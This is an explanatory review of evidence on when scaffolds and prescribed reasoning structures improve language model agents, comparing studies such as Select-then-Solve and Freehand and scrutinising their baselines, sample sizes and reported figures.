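# When structured reasoning helps language model agents

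## Language models, scaffolds and how a gain is measured

A scaffold is the software and prompts that turn a language model into an agent, a system that can act on its surroundings as well as answer questions. Without a scaffold, developers send the model a question and take the answer that comes back. With one, they can give the same model a search engine and a place to run code, and prescribe the order in which it plans, acts and checks its work. A scaffold usually costs more, sometimes many times more, and researchers disagree about how often it produces better results. In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared six arrangements, from a bare question to elaborate multi-step procedures, across four models and ten sets of test tasks. They concluded that structure helps when tools fill an information gap (a fact or observation that the task needs and the model does not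 have). They also concluded that structure hurts when it constrains a model that could already do the task, and that it has no effect at a capability ceiling, the level of difficulty at which no scaffold in the comparison raises the score.

### What a model does in one call

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and cannot call itself again. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says that it "answers one prompt and stops". Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually pay by the token. Everything the model uses in its answer comes from either the context or what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters.

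A model can write out a request to search the web, but the request is only more text. Some other program has to read it, run the search and put the results into the context of a new call. That program is the core of a scaffold. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for the full article:

- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation
- an interface to tools
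- some management of what enters and leaves the context
- at least one control, such as a spending limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions

Scaffolds vary greatly in size. One of the smallest is mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of roughly 100 lines. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven such systems for *Harness Engineering* (2026), and they describe mini-SWE-agent as a simple loop with one prompt template, one tool (the bash command line), a list of past messages and two limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also coding agents, are full commercial products. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports how much text each scaffold places in the context before any work begins. Claude Code places about 12,800 tokens there, made up of its instructions and descriptions of 18 tools.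 Codex places about 11,400, and a scaffold with only bash places 240.

All that text reflects choices that a developer made in advance. In *Freehand*, Luo (2026) uses "preset" for a decision that the scaffold fixes before the model sees the task, such as a workflow, a tool list or a time limit. Even a minimal scaffold has presets. In the tests behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), mini-SWE-agent killed any command that ran longer than 30 seconds, while two larger scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, set no such limit. The most relevant presets here prescribe the order in which a model thinks, acts and checks. Together they make up the scaffold's reasoning structure.

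Most sources from 2026 use "harness" where others use "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as equivalent and gives Claude Code as an example of a harness. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists Claude Code as a scaffold. Hugging Face distinguishes the two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the program that calls the model and runs its tools, but it acknowledges that product makers use "harness" for both together. Barbaste and colleagues call the two words near-synonyms in practice. An evaluation harness, by contrast, runs a finished agent through test tasks and grades the results.

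### One question, six structures

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, with six structures on the same question: what is the first name of the character in the Polish television series *Magda M.* whose actor also played Ray in the Polish version of the American sitcom *Everybody Loves Raymond*? Answering takes three steps: finding the Polish version (*Wszyscy kochają Romana*), finding who played the lead (Bartłomiej Kasprzykowski), and looking up his part in *Magda M.* The correct answer is Wojciech.

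| Structure | Model calls permitted | Tool calls made | Tokens used | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | 0 | 5,192 | Andrzej (wrong) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 1 | 0 | 4,566 | Bartek (wrong) |
| Tool-use loop (ReAct) | 1–15 | 7 | 21,248 | Wojciech |
| Plan-then-execute | 2–16 | 5 | 15,417 | Wojciech |
| Reflection | 3–45 | 3 | 13,177 | Wojciech |
| Code as reasoning (ReCode) | 2–10 | 1 | 1,889 | Piotr (wrong) |

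**Direct prompting** is a single call with no tools and no prescribed steps. The context holds a short instruction and the question. The model can still reason before it answers. GPT-5 has built-in reasoning, which means it learned in training to work through problems step by step without being told to. It used more than 5,000 tokens here to produce one first name.

**Chain-of-thought prompting** is also a single call without tools, but the prompt tells the model to reason step by step in writing before it answers. The model still chooses the steps. A language model produces each token based on all the tokens before it, so it can use a written intermediate result in every later step. On the Polish question, the instruction did not help. GPT-5 could not look anything up under either direct or chain-of-thought prompting, and it gave an invented name both times. It used slightly fewer tokens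 with chain-of-thought prompting, which fits the idea that it was already reasoning at length under direct prompting.

In a **tool-use loop**, which researchers usually call ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model writes a thought and requests a tool. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches the limit, here 15 turns. The model chooses each step, including when to stop, based on a context that includes the latest result. GPT-5 searched first in English, then in Polish, and found the role through the Polish searches. Seven searches made one at a time take about eight model calls, including the final answer. Because the model retains nothing between calls, each call must include all earlier thoughts, queries and results, so the token count grows faster than the number of searches.

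In **plan-then-execute**, the first call asks the model for a numbered plan and tells it not to solve the problem yet. Later calls carry out the plan with tools. The model chooses its own steps, but it commits to them before seeing any search results, and Zhou and colleagues' version does not allow the plan to change. This suits the Polish question well, because the wording already reveals the three lookups and their order. It would suit a task less well if the second step depended on what the first one found.

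**Reflection** adds a critic, normally the same model under a different prompt. The model first solves the problem, using tools if needed, and then receives a second prompt to check its answer for errors. If it finds none, it replies with one fixed word and the process ends. Otherwise, the criticism is added to the context of another call, in which the model revises the answer. This can continue for up to three rounds. The developer fixes the sequence of solving, criticising and revising, while the model controls only what happens within each stage and whether to accept the result. The source of the criticism matters a lot. A failing software test provides external evidence of an error, whereas a model reviewing its own answer may repeat the mistake. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier work that found self-correction unreliable without external feedback.

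The last structure uses **code as the medium of reasoning**. In ReCode, the version Zhou and colleagues tested, the model writes a Python function meant to solve the whole problem, with placeholders for the parts it has not worked out. Further calls fill in the placeholders, sometimes with code that contains new ones. The scaffold runs the finished program, and a final call extracts the answer from the output. Web search is one of the functions the program can use, so the code determines the order of events. On the Polish question the program searched once, which was not enough. Other scaffolds keep the ordinary loop and have the model write code for each action. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues describe one in which the model searches the internet by writing and running a program, in their analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of agents' scores and costs.

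One question is not enough to rank the six structures, but it does show why comparing them is difficult. The three that succeeded differ from the two single-call structures both in the order of work and in having tools, so either difference, or both, could explain their success.

### From prompts to training

These structures appeared within about two years of each other. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting with prompts that contained worked examples, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that an instruction to think step by step could be enough without them. In 2023, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct. Lei Wang and colleagues proposed plan-and-solve prompting that year, originally as a single prompt that asked for a plan and then its execution. Noah Shinn and colleagues also built Reflexion, in which an agent writes down what went wrong in a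 failed attempt and reads those notes before the next one. Researchers began using programs as a medium for reasoning in the same period, although ReCode is more recent.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides what happened next into four overlapping phases. Developers first worked on the wording of prompts, which can clarify a task but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. They then turned to the context, choosing which documents, tool descriptions and memories to include at each step. After that, they worked on the scaffold as a whole, with its feedback loops, checks and recovery from errors. In an early demonstration, the 2024 system SWE-agent raised scores on software repair by redesigning the commands available to a model without changing the model. The phrase "harness engineering" came later; Barbaste and colleagues date it to February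 2026.

In the fourth phase, developers train planning, tool use, verification and error recovery into a model's parameters by having it practise in interactive environments, so that it reasons and calls tools without a prompt explaining how. Scaffolds remain in use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes stronger models as absorbing the simpler parts of a scaffold while making more ambitious scaffolds possible, and points out that any task longer than the context window will still need some scaffold. But reasoning structures now have to improve on a considerably stronger baseline. In 2022, a model without such a structure often answered immediately, whereas by 2025 a model such as GPT-5 worked through the same question first.

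### The gain and its baseline

The gain from a structure is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it, for the same model and the same tasks:

gain = A(M, S, T) − A(M, B, T)

Here A is the share of tasks solved, M the model, T the set of tasks, S the structure under test and B the baseline, the arrangement used as the case without S. Gains are measured in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. A negative gain means that the structure did harm. A gain of zero can mean either that the model needed no help or that the help was not enough, and readers need the scores themselves to tell which.

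The difficulty is mostly in choosing B. On GAIA, the set of research questions that includes the Polish example, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 72% with the tool-use loop, 28% with direct prompting, 40% with chain-of-thought prompting and 68% with plan-then-execute. The gain from the loop is therefore 44 pp over direct prompting, 32 pp over chain-of-thought prompting or 4 pp over plan-then-execute. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The largest is the combined effect of the tools and the loop compared with a bare call, while the smallest is only the effect of deciding as one goes instead of planning first, with the same tools in both cases. Zhou and colleagues count access to tools as part of the structure because people deploy it that way, so their headline figure cannot show how much of the gain comes from the tools alone.

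Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own analysis. They measure most scaffolds against one general-purpose scaffold that already has tools, and they note that many of the others would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls. Zhou and colleagues subtract a different baseline, so the two sets of numbers don't measure the same gain.

Public leaderboards often fail to hold the model fixed. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) stresses that each entry on a coding leaderboard combines a model with the scaffold that drives it, and that the published ranking does not show either one on its own. If a new entry changes both, its higher score is not a gain in the sense used here. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that someone who compares two models under different scaffolds may credit the model with a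 difference that comes from the scaffold.

Agents also vary from run to run, and Anthropic notes that a task which passes once may fail the next time. A rerun baseline measures this variation by running the same model and scaffold again, unchanged. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) calls this the missing control in comparisons of scaffolds. It estimates that a test with 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Zhou and colleagues used 50 GAIA questions, so each question is worth 2 pp. A gap of 44 pp is too large to be explained by this variation, but the 4 pp gap between the loop and plan-then-execute amounts to two questions, which is too few to support a conclusion.

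Accuracy also doesn't reflect how many tokens a structure uses. Zhou and colleagues found that, across their tests with GPT-5, the tool-use loop used about four times as many tokens as direct prompting, and reflection used more than nine times as many. Two structures with equal gains in accuracy can therefore differ greatly in what they are worth.

### The tests that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading. A handful of them supply most of the evidence on scaffolds:

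- **GAIA** poses questions for a general assistant that have short, checkable answers and typically require web search or other tools.
- **SWE-bench** gives an agent real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and in its widely used Verified version a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.
- **SWE-bench Pro** sets harder work of the same general kind in larger codebases; *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision from October 2026, has 642 tasks.
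- **HumanEval** asks for a short Python function that matches a description, and grades it by running it.
- **MATH500** contains 500 competition-style mathematics problems that need several steps of derivation.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** collects expert-level questions from many academic fields.
- **ARC-AGI-3** places an agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

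These benchmarks put very different demands on a scaffold. A HumanEval or MATH500 problem includes all the information needed to solve it, so a search engine adds little, although running code can still catch mistakes. GAIA questions leave out necessary facts by design. In ARC-AGI-3, the missing information exists only inside the environment, so a search engine can't find it.

In 2026, researchers interpreted the evidence in four ways. Zhou and colleagues hold that structure makes up for what a model lacks, and Luo that fixed structure holds strong models back. Gundlach and colleagues consider the scaffold about as important as the model, while *What Does a Harness Buy?* attributes most differences between scaffolds to cost and chance. They disagree about whether gains come from tools or from the prescribed order of work, what planning and reflection add to a plain loop, and whether the gain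 shrinks as models improve. They also disagree about whether a scaffold can extend a model beyond its own limits, and whether anyone can pick the right structure for a task before trying it.

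## The view that structure makes up for what a model lacks

A scaffold can give a model facts it never learned, and it can impose a method the model would not have followed by itself. Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefits of structure to these two kinds of help. If they are right, structure should help weak models more than strong ones on problems within reach of both, and should help every model on questions that need outside information. It should do little for a model that already has the facts and the method. A developer who accepted this view would add structure only for some tasks and would expect to remove some of it as models improve.

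### One framework for six structures

Zhou and colleagues object that researchers usually tested each new structure on tasks that suited it, and changed the model, prompt, tools and benchmark at the same time. Their framework holds more of this constant. All six structures from the *Magda M.* example use the same connection to the model and the same grading code, and the four with tools all have web search and a Python interpreter.

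They ran the structures on GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These were the large Qwen3-Max and the much smaller Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

The tasks came from ten benchmarks. Five supplied 100 tasks each: HumanEval, MATH500, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). AIME, an American mathematics competition, supplied 60, and τ-bench, which simulates customer-service workflows, supplied 51. GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and SEAL, a set of questions about recent events, supplied 50 each. SEAL is probably the benchmark described in *SealQA* (2025), whose annotators wrote natural-sounding questions for which searches return conflicting or misleading results.

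Each model tried each of the 761 tasks once under each structure. Of the 18,264 planned runs, about 18,000 finished. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was zero. Every prompt specified a fixed format for the final answer so that a program could extract it.

### What the structures gained and cost

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first under direct prompting and then under the structure, with the gain in percentage points in brackets. The last row uses the best of the five structures for each model.

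| Structure and benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use loop on GAIA | 28 → 72 (+44) | 44 → 70 (+26) | 18 → 56 (+38) | 12 → 28 (+16) |
| Plan-then-execute on SEAL | 16 → 48 (+32) | 22 → 35 (+13) | 10 → 38 (+28) | 6 → 20 (+14) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on HumanEval | 85 → 70 (−15) | 73 → 99 (+26) | 85 → 94 (+9) | 18 → 64 (+46) |
| Best structure on MATH500 | 86 → 86 (0) | 82 → 80 (−2) | 56 → 50 (−6) | 42 → 34 (−8) |

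The results on GAIA and SEAL best support this view, because all four models improved on both. One SEAL question asks which country was the second-largest rice producer in 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. With direct prompting, GPT-5 relied on its training and wrongly answered India. In the tool-use loop, it made five tool calls and used the search results to reach the correct answer, China.

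Structure added almost nothing when training already supplied the answer. GPT-5 answered 88% of the MMLU questions correctly with direct prompting and 89% with the best structure. On Natural Questions, GPT-5 scored highest with direct prompting.

Structure increased token use whether or not it improved results. Chain-of-thought prompting used up to 1.1 times as many tokens as direct prompting, ReCode 2.8 times, the loop 4, plan-then-execute 6.9 and reflection 9.4. GPT-5 used about 14,000 tokens per task with the loop, instead of 3,500. The loop added 22 correct answers out of 50 on GAIA, while reflection added one on Humanity's Last Exam.

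### The argument from unequal gains

Zhou and colleagues draw their main conclusion from the differences between models. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a structure added a fixed benefit, its gain would be about the same for every model.
2. If it made up for a weakness, its gain would be larger for models with more of that weakness.
3. On HumanEval, chain-of-thought prompting raised Qwen3-30B by 46 pp and lowered GPT-5 by 15 pp, so the benefit is not fixed, and the weaker model gained more.
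4. On GAIA, the loop gave GPT-5 a gain of 44 pp, so a strong model still benefits when a task needs outside information.
5. The gain from structure therefore shrinks as models improve on tasks within their reach, and stays large on tasks that need information from outside.

The third step rules out a fixed benefit, since chance could not plausibly produce a spread of 61 pp on 100 tasks. It is weaker evidence for compensation, because part of the pattern reflects how much room each model has to improve. A model that already solves 85% of the tasks can gain at most 15 pp, while one that solves 18% can gain 82. Dividing each gain by the share of tasks that the model failed under direct prompting adjusts for this limit, and the weakest model then no longer comes first. By that measure, chain-of-thought prompting eliminated 56% of Qwen3-30B's failures on HumanEval, 60% of Qwen3-Max's and 96% of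 Gemini's.

On GAIA, the loop helped every model, but it helped the weakest, Qwen3-30B, least, even though that model had the most room to improve. If the loop simply supplied missing facts, we would expect the weakest model to gain the most. It probably gained less because searching takes skill. The model has to write useful queries, follow up partial results and recognise the answer when it appears. Qwen3-30B also reached 28% with chain-of-thought prompting and no tools, so its gain may not come from search. A preregistered test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, with newer models and three attempts per question, also went against the prediction that more capable models depend less on their scaffold.

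The fifth step divides tasks into two groups to account for both patterns, which is reasonable only if the groups do not depend on the results. One independent criterion is whether the question contains everything needed to answer it. HumanEval, MATH500 and AIME all meet it, so weaker models should gain more on all three. They do on HumanEval, but AIME shows no clear trend. There, the best structure raised Gemini's score by 13 percentage points, Qwen3-Max's by 3 and Qwen3-30B's by 2, and did not improve GPT-5's.

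On MATH500, the text of Zhou and colleagues' paper disagrees with its table of scores. According to the text, the best structure's gain over direct prompting narrows from 23 percentage points for Qwen3-30B to 0 for GPT-5, which the paper presents as confirmation of this view. In the table, however, Qwen3-30B, the weakest model, solved 42% of problems with direct prompting and 34% with the best structure, the largest loss of any model.

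The text and table also disagree on HumanEval. In the text, ReCode leads for all four models "after our format fix". In the table, it leads for GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B, ties with the tool-use loop for Qwen3-Max, and trails the leaders by 18 percentage points for Gemini. On HotpotQA, either the loop or plan-then-execute leads for every model in the text, but reflection leads for Qwen3-30B in the table. These errors matter because Zhou and colleagues use the stability of the rankings to argue that the task, more than the model, determines which structure works best.

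Weaker models didn't gain more on average across the ten benchmarks either. With each benchmark weighted equally, the best single structure improved on direct prompting by 5.3 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.6 for Gemini, 5.2 for Qwen3-Max and 5.0 for Qwen3-30B. The weakest model did gain more in total tasks solved. With its best structure it solved 45 more of the 761 tasks than with direct prompting, compared with 23 more for GPT-5. But without HumanEval the gains are 21 and 22 tasks, so this study's evidence that weaker models gain more comes almost entirely from that one benchmark.

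### Scores that look too low

The HumanEval result also depends on a surprisingly low baseline. Qwen3-30B solved 18% of the tasks with direct prompting and 96% with ReCode. Web search can't explain much of that difference, and the model can evidently write the functions. Either it needed help to use an ability it already had, which is the compensation view, or something about the direct-prompting setup caused failures that had little to do with ability.

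Scores published elsewhere make the second explanation hard to dismiss. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-30B scores 98.0% on MATH500 with its built-in reasoning on and 89.8% with it off, while Zhou and colleagues measured 42%. On the 2024 AIME, the report's scores are 80.4% and 32.8%, while Zhou and colleagues measured 10% on their 60 AIME problems.

Gemini's baselines are low too. Google's announcement of the model, *Gemini 3 Flash*, reports 33.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 14% here. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI performance, lists 96% for it on a mock AIME, compared with 40% here on the competition problems. The samples, prompts and settings differ, and developers have reason to choose settings that favor their models. Still, selecting 100 of 500 problems cannot lower a score from 90% to 42%.

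One possible cause is the direct prompt, which told the model to answer "directly and concisely" and put the final answer in a box. A model that took this literally might have skipped working it needed, or returned a function in a form the grading program could not extract. The remark about a format fix shows that formatting affected at least some of the HumanEval scores. GPT-5 solved 90% of the AIME problems under the same prompt, so any such problem seems to have affected the weaker models more. That alone would make structure seem to compensate for what weaker models lack.

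Coping with an awkward prompt is also an ability, and a scaffold that makes up for its absence is useful, but a better-worded prompt might do the same with almost no overhead. The gain of 46 pp is an upper estimate of what step-by-step reasoning contributed. This objection applies less to GPT-5's gain on GAIA, since the loop still scores 32 pp higher than chain-of-thought prompting.

### How much the small samples can show

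Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one implementation of each structure on one fixed sample of tasks, and that they bundled tools into four of the six structures. A different plan-then-execute prompt, or one that let the model revise its plan, might have scored differently.

Each score also comes from one run over 50 to 100 tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for benchmarks of this size, because the usual formula for a margin of error becomes unreliable. The 95% Wilson intervals for GPT-5's two GAIA scores are 17–42% and 58–83%, which do not overlap, but Qwen3-30B's intervals of 6–24% and 17–42% do overlap. Both structures were tested on the same 50 questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one.

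*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) puts the smallest detectable difference between two models at about 6 points with 50 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 4 points with 100. Smaller differences mean very little. Reflection's 2-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is well below both thresholds.

Some of Gemini's scores are based on even fewer tasks than planned. Its 35% on SEAL is impossible with 50 questions, because every score would be an even percentage, but it would fit 7 correct answers out of 20. Uncertainty estimates are also missing, which is common in this field. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) examined 33 selected comparisons that ran agents on whole tasks and found that only 14 reported uncertainty for the difference being tested.

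All four models are also out of date. Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Flash 4th of 152 models when it came out in December 2025, and now ranks it 61st. Its successor scores 40.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 33.7%, and 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, up from 33.6%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. If structure makes up for what a model lacks, the gains in the table should not carry over unchanged to such models, because they can do more tasks on their own.

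### Newer evidence that weaker models gain more

A later experiment gives the view better support. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks were stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Each strong model could study 195 examples with answers and revise its scaffold several times before the researchers tested it on 3,900 items. They repeated every set-up three times, which directly measures how much the results vary.

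Five of the strong models wrote scaffolds for two target models, GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, the scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini from 48.8% to 75.0%, a gain of 26 pp, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 76.1% to 87.1%, a gain of 11 pp. GPT-5.4-mini gained more with each of the five scaffold writers. A scaffold designed by people brought the two models to 93.9% and 94.1%. This narrowed the gap between them from 27 pp to 0.2 pp, as one would expect if the scaffold supplied what the weaker model lacked.

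The results for single benchmarks suggest a more exact version of the view, in which the gain from a scaffold depends on how badly the model does on the particular task. General strength seems to matter only because stronger models usually do better. On BigToM, one of the four sets of stories, both models started at about 50%, and the stronger one gained slightly more (42 pp against 39). On two other sets, where Gemini 3.5 Flash already scored 82% and 98%, the scaffolds lowered its score by 4 and 2 pp. Across all the combinations, the gain correlated with the room for improvement on that benchmark (r = 0.75).

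Qian and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that scaffolds recover abilities which a model has but does not use reliably. However, their analysis of the scaffolds supports attributing part of the gain to the scaffolds' own code. Many scaffolds answered questions with code instead of calling the target model, and the more they did so, the higher they tended to score (r = 0.72). In one scaffold, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, code and fixed rules answered every item and got 87.9% right. That scaffold would score 87.9% with any target model, so its gain is larger for a weak model only because the weak model scores lower without it, and the gain is not evidence about how the model reasons.

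Prescribed reasoning also accounts for little of the difference between the scaffolds. Those that made GPT-5.4-mini reason step by step averaged 76.5%, compared with 75.8% for those that did not. All of them enforced a strict answer format, so the study cannot isolate the format's effect, but the same kind of help may explain Qwen3-30B's recovery on HumanEval. The scaffolds also had an advantage over the six general-purpose structures because their builders had seen examples from the benchmarks used in the tests.

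*Three Roles, One Model* (2026) describes using structure to make up for the weaknesses of an agent built on a model with 8 billion parameters. On AppWorld, where the agent has to operate simulated apps, most of its failures came from logging in incorrectly, planning badly or sending requests that did not match what an app expected. The developers added a scaffold component for each recurrent kind of error, and performance improved substantially with no change to the model's parameters.

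A model needs some ability to follow a structure before the structure can help. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 72.0% of a set of math and logic problems when it wrote programs to compute the answers. It solved 43.0% with a version of plan-then-execute, the lowest score of the three agent structures compared. According to the study, the likely reason is that a model this small cannot reliably write a plan and follow it.

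## The view that fixed structure holds strong models back

A model strong enough to follow a plan may stick to it even when it would have found a better approach on its own. Luo and nine co-authors, from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, published the main argument for this concern in December 2026. They argue that presets help weaker models but restrict the strongest ones, so developers should let a strong model make as many decisions as it can.

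The idea comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that AI researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods using more computing power eventually outperformed those systems. Applied to scaffolds, the argument is that a preset structure reflects what a developer knew about the failings of earlier models, and stays in place after newer models stop failing that way. The developer also chose the structure without seeing the task, while the model can choose an approach after reading the task.

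*Harness as a Language* (2026) makes a related recommendation, that models be trained inside a minimal loop so that they learn to construct their own workflows and tools. The loop lets a model refer to parts of its context and direct other model calls through code. The paper's experiments support this recommendation, because prompting alone produced memory and self-improvement in such a loop, whereas developers usually build these into specialised scaffolds.

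### What Freehand leaves to the model

Freehand, the scaffold that Luo's team built to test the argument, has a prompt of about 200 words that describes the environment and prescribes no workflow. Its only tool is bash. The model sets a time limit for each command and can leave a slow job running while it does something else.

Freehand also lets the model manage its own memory. It keeps the conversation in a file that the model can edit from the shell, according to *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026), a summary of the project's documentation and press coverage. The model can find the one useful error in a long log and delete the rest. Codex, by contrast, summarises the history automatically when the context is 90% full. After every turn, Freehand shows the model the size of its context, the money it has spent and the time it has taken.

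Freehand's prompt and tool description take up about 350 tokens. According to *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026), Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed text and 23 tools, and Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* instead reports more text in Claude Code than in Codex. Both products change often, so the two counts may cover different versions or settings. On either count, the commercial scaffolds start with more than 20 times as much text as Freehand.

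### Eleven settings and a reversal

Luo's team tested Freehand with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 4 and Terminal-Bench Science (both command-line tasks), OSWorld 2.1 (operating a desktop computer), Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. The comparison covers 11 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. In all 11, Freehand scored higher than the scaffold from the model's developer (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). The team reports an average lead of 5.1 percentage points at 49% lower cost. In a controlled rerun, the other scaffolds took 17% to 62% longer than Freehand.

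If the scaffolds were equally good and each setting were a coin toss, Freehand would win all 11 about once in 2,048 tries. The settings share models and scaffolds, so the result is less certain than that figure suggests, but chance is still a poor explanation for such a consistent lead.

The widest margin came on OSWorld, where Faisal reports 76.2% for GPT-6 Astra with Freehand and 68.3% with Codex. Codex is a coding agent, so a desktop benchmark may not be a fair test of it. Without that setting, Freehand's lead would still average 4.8 percentage points across the other ten settings. OSWorld has a larger effect on the cost comparison. A task there cost $3.96 with Freehand and $14.94 with Codex, a difference that accounts for more than a quarter of the total saving if the reported averages weight every setting equally. Those averages, $3.23 and $6.70 per task, imply a saving of 52%. The published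 49% may instead be the average of the savings in each setting.

Luo's team designed Freehand and also ran the comparison. Some of the fixed text and extra steps in commercial scaffolds may serve purposes that a benchmark does not score, such as stopping an agent from damaging a user's files. Freehand has no sandbox by default, as alokrm notes, so its commands run directly on the user's machine.

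With lower-tier models, the developers' own scaffolds outscored Freehand by 5 to 7 points, according to alokrm. This reversal is the most important result for the argument. If Freehand were simply better engineered, it should have helped every model. The reversal is what one would expect if weaker models rely on presets and stronger ones work better without them.

Other tests agree more about the weaker models than about the stronger ones. Ramp, a financial-software company, ran coding models in their developers' scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only bash. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, picked out the largest and smallest losses from the switch to bash:

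| Model, strongest first | Change with bash only | Score with bash only | Score in developer's scaffold | Ability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −0.4 pp | 73.0% | 73.4% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +3.4 pp | 71.2% | 67.8% | 52 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −9.8 pp | 60.6% | 70.4% | 42 |
| Muse Wonder | −0.8 pp | 57.8% | 58.6% | 41 |
| Grok 4.7 | −9.0 pp | 55.4% | 64.4% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −9.8 pp | 42.6% | 52.4% | 21 |

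The two models with the highest scores on the index did not need their developer's scaffold. But Fable 5.2, the strongest, did no better without it, which suggests that the scaffold was unnecessary for that model, not that it was harmful. Ability also doesn't fully explain the results, since Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly equal index scores, yet one lost nine points more than the other without its scaffold.

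*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) also found no clear average difference between developers' scaffolds and a neutral one for either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. But neither comparison used Freehand, and a scaffold with only bash can still have restrictive presets.

### Which part carries the gain

Freehand differs from Codex in its prompt, tools, time limits, memory and meter. Luo also compares Freehand with a bash-only scaffold that fixes the workflow and time limits, and Freehand outperforms that too. Reducing the tools to one therefore cannot account for the whole gain. The rest could come from the freedom to choose the order of work, the flexible time limits, the editable history, the meter or some combination of them, but this comparison cannot show which.

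A small outside test points to the time limits. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) built two scaffolds and ran each with Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The first prescribed a workflow of exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, supplied four tools, and stopped any command that ran longer than 20 seconds. It also cut long outputs and compressed old results. The second followed Freehand's design, with one shell tool, a time limit that the model chose, an optional memory file and a meter.

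Both scaffolds passed every run on seven ordinary tasks, such as fixing a bug or parsing a log. Alfred and Bob chose the eighth task, which included a 35-second build, to expose the 20-second limit. The prescriptive scaffold passed one of four runs on it, and the minimal scaffold passed all four. So every difference in success came from one preset, the 20-second limit. The other presets may have contributed to the difference in cost on the ordinary tasks, where the minimal scaffold was 13% to 17% cheaper.

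Alfred and Bob did not reproduce the reversal. Haiku, the weaker model, also did better with less structure, probably because the tasks were too easy for it to need help. The test had eight tasks with two runs of each, so it is better evidence of how a time limit does damage than of how often it does.

### How a preset does harm

A fixed order of steps wastes effort when a task does not need one of them. It does more harm when the right second step depends on what the first one reveals. For example, an agent repairing software may plan to change one function, then run the tests and discover that the fault is in a configuration file. In a tool-use loop, the agent can change course immediately, but with a fixed plan it has to work around the plan or carry out steps that no longer make sense.

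**A time limit shorter than the job** makes a correct action look like a failed one, because the scaffold stops the command and the model gets an error unrelated to its work. In Alfred and Bob's test, both models spent 8 to 10 turns on the 35-second build under the fixed limit. When they could set the limit themselves, both chose a longer one and finished in three turns, at about a fifth of the cost. The 30-second limit mini-SWE-agent had in the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* would have stopped the same build.

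Limits on a whole run can do similar damage. In Arjmandi's experiments, 81 runs reached the time limit before the agent declared itself finished, but 22 had already produced a working solution. Counting every cancelled run as a failure would have discarded those solutions.

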